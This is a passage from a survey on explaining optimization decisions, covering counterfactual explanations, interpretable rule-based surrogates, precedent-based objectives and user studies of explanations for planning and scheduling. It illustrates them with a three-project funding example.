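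The knapsack problems also allowed fractions of items, which avoids the jumps in the table above. For yes-or-no decisions, CLEMO's formula gives a probability that can only rise or only fall as a given figure grows. Such a formula cannot correctly predict all three decisions about A, which the optimizer chooses at a budget of 9, rejects at 10 and chooses again at 11.

### Asking for the change instead

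Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, regard sensitivity analysis as a "factual" explanation, since it starts from a change and works out the effect. A *counterfactual explanation* starts from the effect that somebody wants and looks for a small change in the data that would produce it. For the sponsor of A, there are two obvious ones:

- If A cost 5 instead of 6, the best set would be A and B, worth 18.
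- If A were worth more than 15 instead of 10, the best set would be A alone.

Both are true, but the sponsor would act on them differently. The sponsor can lower the cost by finding a cheaper supplier. The worth is probably the fund's own judgement, so to raise it the sponsor would have to improve the project a great deal or persuade the fund that it had badly underrated A. The difference also matters to the other sponsors, because a cheaper A pushes out only C, while a more valuable A pushes out both B and C.

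Explanations like these can help both buyers and suppliers. Kurtz and colleagues describe a model that the UN World Food Programme uses to choose foods that meet people's nutritional needs at the lowest cost. A supplier who sells nothing wants to know what price cut would get her product into the basket, and the programme benefits if she offers that cut.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, 2021) proposed computing such changes by *inverse optimization*, which takes a solution and finds the smallest change in the data that would make it the best. A counterfactual question is looser because it specifies only part of the solution. The sponsor of A insists only on A and doesn't mind what else the fund supports.

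*Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming* (Korikov and Beck, 2021) extended the idea to constraint programming, a family of methods common in scheduling. In the paper's example, someone asks why a schedule does not deliver order A in two days and order B in five. Combining constraint programming with integer programming was substantially faster than integer programming alone, especially on problems that suit constraint programming.

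These methods change only the figures in the objective, which for the projects means the worths and not the costs. A later version by Korikov and Beck, which Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, also use, works with a growing list of rivals. If only A's worth may change, it goes like this:

1. Find the smallest change that makes some set with A at least as good as every rival on the list. The list is empty, so A's worth stays at 10.
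2. Solve the problem with that figure. The solver returns B and C, worth 15, which beats A alone, so B with C goes on the list.
3. Repeat. A's worth now has to be at least 15. The solver finds nothing better than 15, so the search stops.

*Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) uses minimal conflicts and looks for constraints to relax. This fits the correction sets described earlier, one of which was the budget. But saying only that the budget would have to be relaxed omits the most useful detail, that one more unit would be enough.

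### Weak, strong and relative counterfactuals

At a worth of exactly 15, A ties with B and C, and the solver may still return B and C. Kurtz and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of counterfactual:

| Kind | What the change guarantees | A's worth would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one best solution includes A | 15 |
| Strong | Every best solution includes A | 16, in whole numbers |
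| Relative | Some solution with A comes close enough to the original best value | 12, if the fund accepts a fifth less than 15 |

The sponsor could safely act only on a strong counterfactual. With a relative one, B with C could still be better, and somebody at the fund would have to decide to accept a worse option.

The difference can be expensive. In one of their examples, a buyer needs food with enough energy, protein and fat, and the cheapest choice is to buy only wheat, all from Supplier 1. Supplier 2 asks what price changes would make it best to buy at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice from her. The weak counterfactual is to cut her bean price by about 90% and her rice price by 94%. When the researchers solved the problem again with those prices, there was a tie, and the solver still chose wheat from Supplier 1, so Supplier 2 would have sold nothing despite the cuts.

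The relative counterfactual was to cut her wheat price by 94%. The buyer would then have bought wheat from her, but no beans or rice. The search for a strong counterfactual found nothing in two hours.

Relative counterfactuals are much easier to compute because nobody has to prove that the new solution is the best. In problems without whole-number choices, Kurtz and colleagues often found one in about the time it took to solve the original problem. When only prices could change in a larger version of the food problem, relative counterfactuals took a fraction of a second and weak ones took up to a minute. The strong results were too unreliable to report.

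### The cost of computing them

The search is much harder when choices must be whole numbers. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a weak or strong counterfactual exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class that also covers minimal corrections to a user's beliefs. This holds even if only the numbers in one constraint may change. Just checking a proposed weak counterfactual means solving two optimization problems, one with the changed data and one that also requires the desired outcome, and confirming that their optimal values match.

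They tested exact methods on 960 knapsack-style problems with 10 to 40 items, allowing changes of up to 5%. They found the smallest change for 668 problems. For 250 others, their software reported that no change within that limit would work. The remaining 42, all with 30 or 40 items, were unfinished after 10 hours.

Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, give up the guarantee of the smallest change in return for speed. Their idea is easiest to see if only the costs of A and B can change. As long as the budget covers A alone, three questions settle whether A gets in:

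1. Can the fund afford A with B? If yes, A is in.
2. If not, can it afford A with C? If yes, A is in.
3. If not, can it afford B with C? If yes, A is out. If no, A is in.

Each question is whether one particular solution fits the changed data. Goerigk and colleagues justify these questions by proving that, under mild assumptions, the smallest change to a constraint lies at a point where some solution only just fits. Large problems have too many solutions to ask about them all, so the method tries random changes, checks which ones give the desired outcome, and builds a decision tree that separates the successes from the failures. In each promising branch, it then finds the point nearest the original data and tries to move it closer.

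They compared the new tree method with the exact method on 159 of the knapsack-style problems. Both methods found a counterfactual for 125 of them, and the exact method found 13 more that the new method missed. On the 125, the new method's median change was under 3% larger and took 21 seconds to find instead of 989. An ordinary decision tree, which splits on one figure at a time, gave changes almost 20% larger. The comparison is a little uneven, since the new method could make fractional changes, while the exact method could use only whole numbers.

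The researchers also tried problems in which a company decides where to open facilities for 50 customers. No exact method can handle these, so nobody knows how close the answers come to the smallest change. The new method found much smaller changes than an ordinary tree for questions about what would close a facility, but the ordinary tree was slightly better and far faster for questions about what would open one. No method found an answer to 18 of the 100 questions, though answers may exist, since the tree method cannot show that a counterfactual doesn't exist.

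### Which of the smallest changes?

Even a perfect search may leave several answers to choose from. If the costs and the budget can change by whole units, seven changes of a single unit would each get A in:

| Change | New best set |
|---|---|
| A costs 5 | A and B |
| B costs 4 | A and B |
| C costs 4 | A and C |
| The budget is 11 | A and B |
| The budget is 9 | A |
| B costs 6 | A |
| C costs 6 | A |

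The sponsor of A controls only one of these changes. Three of them work by making B and C unaffordable together, so someone could truthfully tell the sponsor that A would have won if the fund had had less money.

If fractions of a unit count, these odd answers become smaller than the alternatives. Raising B's cost to 5.01 is enough, but so is half that increase, and half of that, so there is no smallest change. Kurtz and colleagues suspect that gaps like this caused much of the numerical trouble in their experiments. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only whole-number changes, but their method still tends to make the chosen items worse. In one example, the optimizer picks items with a total weight of 2,401 to meet a requirement of 2,358. The smallest change that would bring in any of four rejected items is to take a total of 44 off the weights of the chosen items, which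 leaves them one unit short and the rejected items unchanged.

Which change is smallest also depends on how people measure change. Most of these experiments add up the changes in all the figures, so a unit of cost counts the same as a unit of worth. Somebody has to decide whether that makes sense for projects, and the decision affects the explanation the sponsor gets.

### Changes nobody can make

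The obvious remedy is to limit the search to figures the person asking can influence. Kurtz and colleagues let each supplier change only her own products, by up to 100%, but this still produced some strange advice. When Supplier 2 could also change the nutrients in her food, the strong counterfactual was to give her beans away and remove all the energy from them. In the larger food problem, the relative counterfactual for a supplier who didn't sell wheat was to start selling it at a price of 1, when others charged 300. To get sensible explanations, somebody who knows the business has to set realistic limits.

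A change that nobody can make may still be worth knowing about. Goerigk and colleagues give the example of a district that would have got a health centre if its population had been 10% higher. The district can't quickly raise its population, but it can check whether the planners used an old census. It would be a mistake to offer the population increase as advice, though. Aydın and colleagues warn that working through counterfactuals by trial and error is tiring and can make frustrated people more dissatisfied.

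### Sudden jumps

Trial and error is likely because making half of the required change often has no effect on the decision. If the sponsor cuts A's cost to 5.5, A and B together still cost 10.5 and the fund still rejects A. Going slightly past the threshold can also change much more than the item in question. Engelhardt and colleagues asked what would make certain delivery routes avoid a given stop. In about half of the cases the new route differed only slightly from the old one, and in the rest it was completely new.

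Very small changes can also be enough to alter the decision. In their knapsack-style problems, the smallest such changes altered the weights by only a quarter of a percent on average. A user whose cost estimates could be off by 5% should probably conclude that the decision was close, which is more useful to know than the exact change.

Some counterfactuals are safer to generalise than others. If A gets in at a cost of 5, it also gets in at 4, provided nothing else changes, because a cheaper A still fits wherever it fitted before and the sets without A are no better than before. The same holds if A's worth rises. It doesn't hold for the budget, because A gets in if the budget rises to 11 but also if it is cut by one unit. A sponsor who hears only "A would have won with a budget of 11" would naturally assume that a smaller budget hurts A.

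The other projects can also change before the next round. Suppose the sponsor raises A's value to 16, but C's value rises from 7 to 9. B and C are then worth 17 together, and A loses again. If the sponsor had instead cut A's cost to 5, A would have been selected alongside C.

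## Restricting the optimizer to choices that a short rule can state

Every method so far explains a choice the optimizer has already made. Another approach is to restrict the optimizer to choices that follow from a short rule. If the rule maps each situation to a solution, users can apply it themselves and know the answer in advance. This is probably the best argument for explicit rules, because such a rule passes the prediction test by design.

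Goerigk and Hartisch develop the idea in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*. They call a procedure *explainable* if somebody can justify its answer afterwards, and *interpretable* if a user can work out the answer from the problem's data. They admit that interpretability depends on the user, since a specialist could follow the standard algorithm for linear programming by hand. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) finds no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, although researchers generally accept small rules and decision trees.

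### Two short rules for the three projects

The fund could replace its optimizer with the greedy rule "fund projects in order of worth per unit of cost until the money runs out", which picks A and gets 10 instead of 15. It could instead use the rule "fund every project that costs at most 5", which picks B and C.

| Budget | Best set | Greedy rule | "Costs at most 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A, worth 10 | A, worth 10 | B and C, over budget |
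| 10 | B and C, worth 15 | A, worth 10 | B and C, worth 15 |
| 11 | A and B, worth 18 | A and B, worth 18 | B and C, worth 15 |

The greedy rule finds the best set at every whole-number budget except 10. Over the budgets from 5 to 16, it collects 173 of a possible 178, or 97%. That average makes the rule look excellent, but at this fund's budget of 10 it misses a third of the achievable worth.

The greedy rule always loses less than the value of the first project that doesn't fit. Even if the fund could buy part of a project, the best it could do would be to take everything the greedy rule had chosen before that point, plus part of that project. With hundreds of small projects this limit is a small part of the total, but with three large ones it can be most of it.

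The cost rule doesn't take the budget into account, so it overspends if the budget falls to 9. It also fails if sponsors respond to it by cutting their costs. If the sponsor cuts A's cost to 5, the rule funds all three projects, for a total of 15.

### Searching for the best small tree

Goerigk and Hartisch have the solver find the best rule of a permitted size. In their example, a company has to buy exactly two of five projects as cheaply as possible. Prices change from one occasion to the next, and the company has ten past price lists.

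Write c₁, …, c_N for the past price lists, a for a rule, and a(c) for the solution that the rule picks when the prices are c. Let 𝒜 be the set of rules that count as simple enough, and let c · x be the total price of solution x. The task is then:

- minimise c₁ · a(c₁) + c₂ · a(c₂) + … + c_N · a(c_N)
- over all rules a in 𝒜

The goal here is to find a rule that does well across all the price lists, whereas in an ordinary optimization problem it is to find one solution for one price list. The sum can be replaced by another measure, such as the worst-case cost. In the example, 𝒜 contains decision trees with two questions, each comparing the price of one project with a threshold.

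They write the search as a single model with whole-number choices, but it is easier to follow as a list of steps:

1. Pick two questions. Any threshold between two neighbouring past prices sorts the past cases in the same way, so one threshold per gap is enough.
2. Sort the past cases into the four branches.
3. In each branch, add up the price lists and solve the ordinary problem once for the totals.
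4. Repeat for other pairs of questions and keep the pair with the lowest overall cost.

A faster version chooses the best first question and keeps it fixed while looking for the second. With 20 past cases, it was about a hundred times faster than the full model, and its rules were only slightly worse.

Their tree for the ten price lists is this:

| Price of project 2 | Price of project 3 | Buy |
|---|---|---|
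| 5.5 or less | 6 or less | 2 and 3 |
| 5.5 or less | More than 6 | 2 and 5 |
| More than 5.5 | 6 or less | 3 and 5 |
| More than 5.5 | More than 6 | 1 and 5 |

Over the ten cases, the tree costs 63, compared with at least 93 for buying the same pair every time and 53 for solving each case separately. The tree is short enough to check by hand, so a reader can find mistakes that few people could find in a solver's log. For example, the second row chooses projects 2 and 5, which cost 15 in total over the two past cases that lead to it, while projects 2 and 4 would cost 10. Correcting that row would reduce the tree's cost to 58.

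Buying the two cheapest projects is a shorter rule that is always right for this problem. The search could not find it because 𝒜 contained only trees that test one price at a time. The "best rule" is therefore only the best of the rules allowed in the search. The tree's one advantage is that its user needs to know only two of the five prices.

The method can also handle constraints that change. Suppose the fund had budgets of 9, 10 and 11 in its last three rounds, and its rule may include one condition on the budget. The best rule is "B and C if the budget is at least 10, otherwise A", worth 40 over the three rounds, versus 43 for solving each round separately. But the solver only checks that each solution fits the past cases in its own branch, so if the next budget is 5, the rule still picks A, which costs 6.

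### The measured loss

Goerigk and Hartisch tested their trees on finding routes through a road network. They scored each tree on a scale where 0% means doing no better than the best fixed route and 100% means taking the best route every time.

On artificial grids, the paper compares the trees with a method that also picks a few routes in advance but can then assign any case to any of them, without a rule that a person could follow. With four routes and enough past cases, the trees did about three percentage points worse on new cases. With two routes there was no gap. The paper's conclusion that interpretability worsens results by only a few percentage points is based on this comparison.

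The trees did worse on real traffic. The test used 4,363 snapshots of traffic speeds in Chicago, collected over 46 days, and scored the trees on the half that had not been used in the search. Trees with two routes achieved 12.1% of the possible gain, and trees with four achieved 17.6%. When the trees' questions were limited to the day and the time, which most people would find natural, these figures fell to 1.8% and 2.7%. Traffic speeds were too volatile for a rule like "before 7am" to help much.

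These percentages are shares of the possible gain, not of the travel time. If the best fixed route were 5% slower than the ideal, a tree that scored 17.6% would be about 4% slower than the ideal. Still, the result suggests that some problems have no short rule that does well. A tree with four branches can recommend at most four solutions, which is very few if the best one changes often.

A rule can also go wrong when someone enters a wrong figure. Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2024), in *Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization*, give an example with two routes and five past cases. The rule is to take the first route if its first stretch costs at most 5. It picks the better route in all five cases, for a total cost of 36. In one case that stretch costs 10. If the user reads it as 5, the rule selects a route that costs 18 instead of 4, and the total rises to 50. A different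 decision tree does equally well on correct figures, and its total cost rises far less under the worst misreading. They also prove that if the readings can be wrong enough, no tree beats always using the same solution.

### Rules that leave part of the choice to the user

A rule that dictates a complete solution is rigid, so *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree that fixes only some features of the solution. For a journey across Chicago, the tree lists the districts to pass through, and the driver chooses the streets. For a company, it could divide the budget between marketing and production according to demand, and a manager would then choose the projects.

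This helped a great deal in an experiment on Chicago's street network with generated traffic. The researchers built the trees from ten cases and tested them on 1,000 new ones. On a scale like the earlier one, where 1 is the best possible, trees that specified whole routes scored 0.90 on the ten cases and 0.40 on the new ones. Trees that listed districts scored 0.95 and 0.86, respectively.

But these scores overstate how good the looser rules are, because the researchers assumed that the user always finds the best solution the rule allows, and used a solver to find it. In the extreme case, where all projects belong to one category, the rule is just "spend the budget on projects", which scores a perfect 1 but explains nothing. A user who needs a solver to carry out the rule still has to explain the solver's choice.

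### Pointing to similar past cases

People often justify a decision by precedent. Aigner and colleagues build this into the objective by having the optimizer prefer solutions that resemble those chosen in similar situations. In symbols, it minimises

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · Σ λᵢ · d(x, xᵢ) / (1 + β · D(I, Iᵢ))

Here f(x) is the ordinary cost of solution x, I is the current situation, and the sum runs over similar past situations Iᵢ with their solutions xᵢ. The distance d measures how much two solutions differ, and D does the same for situations. When β is above 0, closer precedents count for more. The score λᵢ, between −1 and 1, measures how good the past decision was, so the optimizer can steer away from bad precedents. The weight α sets how much cost matters compared with precedent.

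Suppose the fund chose A last year, when the projects were the same and the budget was 9. This year it subtracts 2 from the worth of a set for every project the set treats differently from last year. B with C differs on all three projects, so it scores 15 − 6 = 9, and A wins with 10. Choosing A gives up 5 in worth, but the fund can tell the sponsors of B and C, "In a very similar round last year, we funded A." That explanation is true and easy to understand, but it omits the one difference that matters, the extra unit of budget that makes B with C affordable.

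On an artificial network of two districts joined by three bridges, routes had to be about 20% longer to score above 0.9 out of 1 for resemblance to precedent. When only the choice of bridge counted, full resemblance made routes 10% longer. On real Chicago data, the increase was less than 3%. These losses look much smaller than those of the trees, but they measure different things, and the ordinary best routes in Chicago already scored about 0.75 for resemblance.

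This approach depends on what counts as similar. Aigner and colleagues warn that a meaningless feature, such as "the route leaves the starting point", makes all routes look similar. They also warn that a roster that follows precedent may unfairly keep giving the same people the bad shifts.

*Feature Selection for Data-Driven Explainable Optimization* (Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues, 2025) uses software to choose the features. The software looks for a small set such that past cases with similar values for those features also had similar solutions. Finding the best set is NP-complete, so in practice the software starts from a random set and keeps swapping features as long as that improves the set.

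In part of central Chicago, a few chosen features often led to shorter routes than comparing the traffic on every street. In a test on the whole network that used only traffic totals for areas of the city, the chosen features did slightly worse than the full comparison overall, but better for a journey confined to the south, where traffic in the north is irrelevant.

The right feature may not be obvious. The researchers describe two roads between the same two points. Grouping past cases by either road's cost, or by the sum of both, mixes cases with different answers, and only the difference between the costs groups them correctly. For the three projects, a budget of 10 is equally close to 9 and 11, but its best set matches neither. The feature that would work is whether B and C fit together while A and B do not, and anyone who can state that has nearly solved the problem.

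### Why this rule?

Pointing to a rule does not always explain it, although Goerigk and Hartisch hold that an interpretable procedure is automatically explainable because one can point to the rule. Doctors could apply MYCIN's rules without understanding them, and a sponsor can predict every result of "fund projects that cost at most 5" without knowing why the limit is 5.

A rule that a solver has found may not have the usual kind of rationale. The threshold of 5.5 for project 2 is halfway between the past prices 4 and 7, with no other past price between them, and a threshold of 5 or 6 would have sorted the ten cases identically. In Chicago, many of the trees used traffic on particular stretches of the Lake Michigan shore. The researchers suggest that steady heavy traffic makes those stretches good indicators of conditions elsewhere, but a driver following the tree would have to guess that.

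The original question also comes back one level up. The sponsor of B can ask why the fund uses this rule and not another, and the answer is that no other rule of the same size did better on past cases. Only a solver can show that, and Goerigk and Hartisch say outright that they do not claim the search for the rule is interpretable. Trees have their own flaws as explanations as well, since a path can contain conditions that the decision did not need, as Izza and colleagues showed. (The trees that Goerigk and colleagues use to find counterfactuals avoid the issue, because no user has to read them.)

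### Who might accept the loss

The loss seems easiest to justify for operators who make the same kind of decision repeatedly and may not have time to run a solver. A courier can work from a list of districts, but a tourist who has just landed needs an exact route. Goerigk and colleagues recommend their looser rules only for people who know the field and have the authority to decide. They recommend fixed solutions for everyone else.

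Predictability can also matter more than a slightly better plan. A worker who can tell from next week's orders whether there will be a weekend shift can arrange childcare. An overseer can publish a rule in advance and check that the fund applied it to everyone. Pegler and colleagues cite research suggesting that people favour solutions they can simulate or justify, even over better ones they can't follow.

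A simple rule can benefit some people and leave others worse off. Under the greedy rule, the fund loses 5, the sponsors of B and C lose their funding, and the sponsor of A, who might otherwise have asked for an explanation, gets funded. For a large one-off decision, such as where to build a hospital, there seems to be little reason to accept a worse result for the sake of a rule that nobody will use again.

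By running the optimizer alongside the rule, a model owner can at least measure how much worse the rule's choice is. For this fund, the gap would be 0 at a budget of 9 or 11 and 5 at a budget of 10. The fund could then follow the rule in most years and make an exception when the gap is large, but it would have to explain the exception, and sponsors could no longer be certain what to expect from the rule.

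## Experiments with people

Researchers have proposed many more ways of explaining an optimizer's choice than they have tested on users. Some experiments measure whether an explanation helps people do a task better. Others ask people which explanation they prefer, or how satisfied or trusting they feel. The two kinds of result can differ, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them.

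### Finding a better combination of goals

The clearest evidence that explanations help concerns conflicts between goals, such as the parent's dinner that clashes with the children's match. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) compared people who could ask a planner about such conflicts with people who couldn't.

The researchers recruited fluent English speakers online and gave them three planning tasks: a family afternoon (13 possible goals), parcel deliveries by two trucks with limited fuel (15 goals), and a Mars rover that collects and sends data (14 goals). Each goal was worth a fixed number of points. Participants ticked the goals they wanted, and the planner either produced a plan that met them or reported that none existed. They could then change their selection and try again, for up to 30 minutes. They earned £5, plus a bonus of up to £2.50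 that grew with their best score.

Half of the participants could also ask why a plan missed a goal, or why there was no plan. Neither the planner nor the explanations took the points into account, so participants had to find the best combination themselves.

For each task, the researchers recruited until they had 50 people with explanations and 50 without. In all three tasks, the group with explanations had the higher average score throughout. The last three columns show the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if explanations made no difference.

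| Task | Minimal conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deliveries | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Explanations helped from the start in the family task and after a while in the delivery task. In the rover task, people with explanations did better at first, but the others caught up.

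The researchers think experience with the software matters more in the rover task, because people who had already done another task with explanations scored higher than newcomers. But among experienced people alone, those with explanations were still not significantly ahead, though these groups were smaller. People may also have needed less help with the rover because its conflicts were easier to see. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues say in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, a smaller first version of the study, that conflicts between only two goals are easy to spot and remember. The rover task has 22 of these, and the family afternoon has three.

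The comparison also has a flaw that probably favours explanations. The researchers removed people who could ask questions but never did, and they report a dropout rate of 25% among first-time participants. They couldn't apply the same filter to the other group, which had no way to ask questions. People who never ask questions may also put less effort into the task, so the filter may have removed low scores from only one group.

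Participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks, including the rover task, where explanations made no clear difference to the score.

People who received no explanations said what kind they would have liked. About 16% of their answers described the conflicts that the other group could ask about. Another 14% were about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, or whether a child could leave a guitar at the music lesson. Everyone had a written description and a picture of the task, but these evidently didn't make clear what was allowed.

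### Typing questions or choosing them from a list

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether presenting the same conflicts better would help more. Their 131 participants, also members of the public, had 15 minutes to plan a larger family afternoon with 19 goals. One group of 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from templates. The other 66 could type any question into a chat, where a language model translated it for the conflict-finding software and put the software's answer into words.

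| | Fixed questions | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who found the best combination | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores is not significant. The scores varied so widely that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point in favour of the fixed questions to 2 points in favour of the chat. Yet the chat group rated their interface significantly higher on both questions about how much it had helped.

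In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the other group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit from using the chat a lot. But participants chose how many questions to ask, so the keenest may have both asked more and tried harder.

The 19 goals in this task are worth 37 points in total, and the best combination drops six of them. One of the six is the parent's drink with friends. It is worth 3 points, and no goal is worth more, but it keeps the family's only driver busy from three to five in the afternoon, presumably when the children need lifts between the gymnasium and their music lessons. Anyone who starts with the highest-scoring goals is likely to keep the drink, just as a greedy method keeps A in the three-project example. In the 2022 study, 19% of the answers about strategy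 described starting with the most valuable goals.

Lay users in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions, so the chat also suggested some. About 62% of the questions in the chat group came from these suggestions. This supports Aigner and colleagues, who doubt that people usually have an alternative in mind. The chat group therefore had two advantages, freedom in wording and hints about what to ask, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

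Fouilhé and colleagues had no group without explanations because they relied on the 2022 result. They also excluded people who never used the explanations. Participants saw which goals a plan achieved but not the plan itself, so the scores don't measure whether anyone could follow a plan.

### Correcting schedules at a software company

The participants in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) were 28 employees of Terranova, which makes software for utility companies. An optimizer's schedule often needs changing at short notice, for example when a worker calls in sick, and the person who changes it may not see what else the change affects.

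Their tool treats each assignment of a job to a worker as an *argument*. Two arguments attack each other if they can't both hold, such as when they give the same job to different workers. The tool then adjusts the attacks wherever moving a job, or swapping two, would reduce the heaviest workload. A schedule passes if its arguments don't attack one another and together attack every argument outside it. If it fails, the missing or misplaced attack shows what is wrong, such as a worker who lacks a skill. The tool also suggests changes.

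Participants had to improve flawed schedules and usually also state the cost of the heaviest workload after the change. In one question, one worker had job B and another had jobs C, D and A, and the right answer was to move C to the first worker. Everyone answered half the questions by hand and half with the tool. The researchers varied the order and the question set between four groups.

Participants who knew the field answered 54% of questions correctly by hand and 74% with the tool. Their median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

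The survey took almost two and a half hours on average, and in one of the four groups only half of the participants finished it. The percentages count only the questions that people answered. If people skipped the hardest ones, the figures are too high, and if they skipped more of them in one condition, the comparison is biased too. The significance test also treats the 608 answers as independent, although they came from only 28 people.

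It is also hard to tell how much the explanations contributed. The people working by hand had no software, while the tool calculated costs, drew charts and listed possible improvements. Someone could accept its suggestions without reading any of the explanations, and this would often have been enough to produce a correct schedule, since a schedule counted as correct if it passed the tool's own checks. A fairer comparison would have been with the same tool without the explanations.

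On two questions where the tool did not help, people had to look beyond its suggestions, and few did. In one, a job needed two instruments that different workers held. Moving the job couldn't solve this, and the tool's suggestions led people in a loop. The solution was to move one of the instruments first, but only 29% of the people who answered found a correct schedule. In the other, the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best, and according to the paper, every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards.

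### Satisfaction with an unwelcome decision

The remaining studies mostly examine what people think of explanations. In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) asked 207 computer science students to imagine that an algorithm had made a decision affecting them and other people. They deliberately chose decisions that treated participants badly, such as leaving their belongings out of a shared storage room or giving them a bad seat at a wedding.

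Each participant then received one of three replies:

- *An apology*: "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated."
- *A short explanation*: how much worse the overall result would be if the participant got their wish.
- *A full explanation*: who would gain and who would lose, and by how much.

To produce the real explanations, the software adds the participant's wish to the model and solves it again, with a penalty for each difference from the original solution. The penalty is there because comparison plans can differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. For the sponsor of A, the short explanation would be that funding A would lower the fund's total worth by 5. The full one would add that the fund would gain 10 from A but lose 8 from B and 7 from C.

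Participants rated their satisfaction with the decision and their desire to complain, both from 1 to 5, before and after the reply. Each cell shows satisfaction first and desire to complain second.

| Scenario | Before | After the apology | After the short explanation | After the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage room | 1.5 / 4.3 | 1.6 / 4.1 | 2.2 / 3.8 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| Sharing out tasks | 1.8 / 3.8 | 1.6 / 4.0 | 2.7 / 2.7 | 2.6 / 2.9 |
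| Wedding seating | 1.1 / 4.4 | 1.4 / 4.2 | 2.2 / 3.8 | 2.5 / 3.4 |
| Delivery routes | 2.1 / 3.9 | 2.0 / 3.6 | 2.6 / 3.3 | 2.9 / 2.9 |

The apology served as a placebo and changed little. The real explanations did significantly better in every scenario, so people were responding to their content and not just to getting a reply. People were still fairly dissatisfied, which is reasonable since the decision hadn't changed.

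In a second experiment, 40 computer science students and graduates saw either full explanations or counterfactuals generated with Korikov and Beck's method. In the storage scenario, the desire to complain fell from 4.4 to 3.1 after a full explanation but only to 3.8 after a counterfactual. In the seating scenario, both brought it down to 2.6. The researchers left out the delivery scenario because the counterfactuals would have amounted to advice to change the distances between places on the map.

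Zehtabi and colleagues treat a lower desire to complain as a success, but that is only good if the complaint would have been unjustified. Their decisions were all optimal and their models had no mistakes, so they didn't test cases where a complaint would be justified. If the cost of 6 for A is a typing error, for instance, the sponsor ought to complain, and an explanation that calms the sponsor does harm.

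Participants also answered a question about the scenario, such as what the algorithm was trying to achieve. The researchers used it only to discard 34 responses from people who answered it incorrectly. They did not compare how well people understood the decision after different explanations.

### Which reasons people prefer

Employees at the bank J.P. Morgan had to share a limited number of desks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company ranked their requests by type: first a minimum number of days in the office, then important meetings, then days with colleagues, and last a preferred weekday. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) presents software that explains to an employee why they did not get a preferred day. The reason it gives for each desk in use that day is a request that ranks at least as high as the employee's own.

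The researchers asked 10 managers and assistants, all familiar with the scheduling tool, to write explanations for two imaginary cases. They needed about three minutes for each, while the software needed less than a second. Then 28 employees saw six explanations per case, three from the software and three from the managers and assistants, and picked the three they found most satisfying. The software's explanations got 55 of the 84 picks in one case and 51 in the other. The most popular explanation in both cases cited the highest-ranked requests possible, and about four in five participants picked it.

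The most popular human explanation was also the vaguest. An employee called Edith had wanted to come in on a Thursday, and the explanation was that too many people had asked for that day. It got 17 picks, while one of the generated explanations got 14.

That explanation leaves out something important. Two of the five desks went to George and Charlie, who had no meeting on Thursday and hadn't named it as a preferred day. Each of them needed at least four days in the office that week and was away for one, so both had to come in on the other four, including Thursday. The participants couldn't have noticed this, because the researchers showed them only Edith's requests and schedule. They were judging how satisfying the reasons sounded and couldn't check whether they were true.

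It is unclear how much detail people want in an explanation. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) showed 130 people recruited online a schedule for two meetings and an alternative that the software had not chosen. Each participant read two explanations, one citing two people's preferences and the other citing three or four.

| Comparison | Shorter one easier to understand | Would give the shorter one to others |
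|---|---|---|
| Two reasons or three | 41 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Two reasons or four | 51 of 63 | 49 of 63 |

Zehtabi and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were more satisfied with full explanations than with short ones, significantly so for seating and delivery routes. The studies may not conflict, because people may want more information but not more reasons for the same conclusion. In the software that Rachmut and colleagues built, the shortest explanation lists the costs of the alternative only until they add up to at least the cost of the chosen schedule, so any further reason supports a point already made. The full explanations in the other study added information about who would gain and who would lose.

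"Easier to understand" was also the participants' own judgement. The researchers did not check whether people who read the shorter explanation could answer questions about the schedule.

The length of a step-wise explanation is not a reliable guide to its difficulty either. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) give two ways to work out that a Sudoku cell contains a 6. One uses four known cells and three constraints, and the other uses eight known cells and one constraint. The first has fewer parts, but the researchers consider the second easier. The formula that Bogaerts and colleagues set by hand also rates the second as easier, with a score of 13 against 19 (lower is easier).

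Foschini and colleagues let software learn such a formula from people's choices. The software counts features of each step, such as the row, column and block constraints it uses, and gives each count a weight. A person sees two steps and picks one. The software then raises the weights of whatever the rejected step had more of and lowers those of whatever the chosen step had more of.

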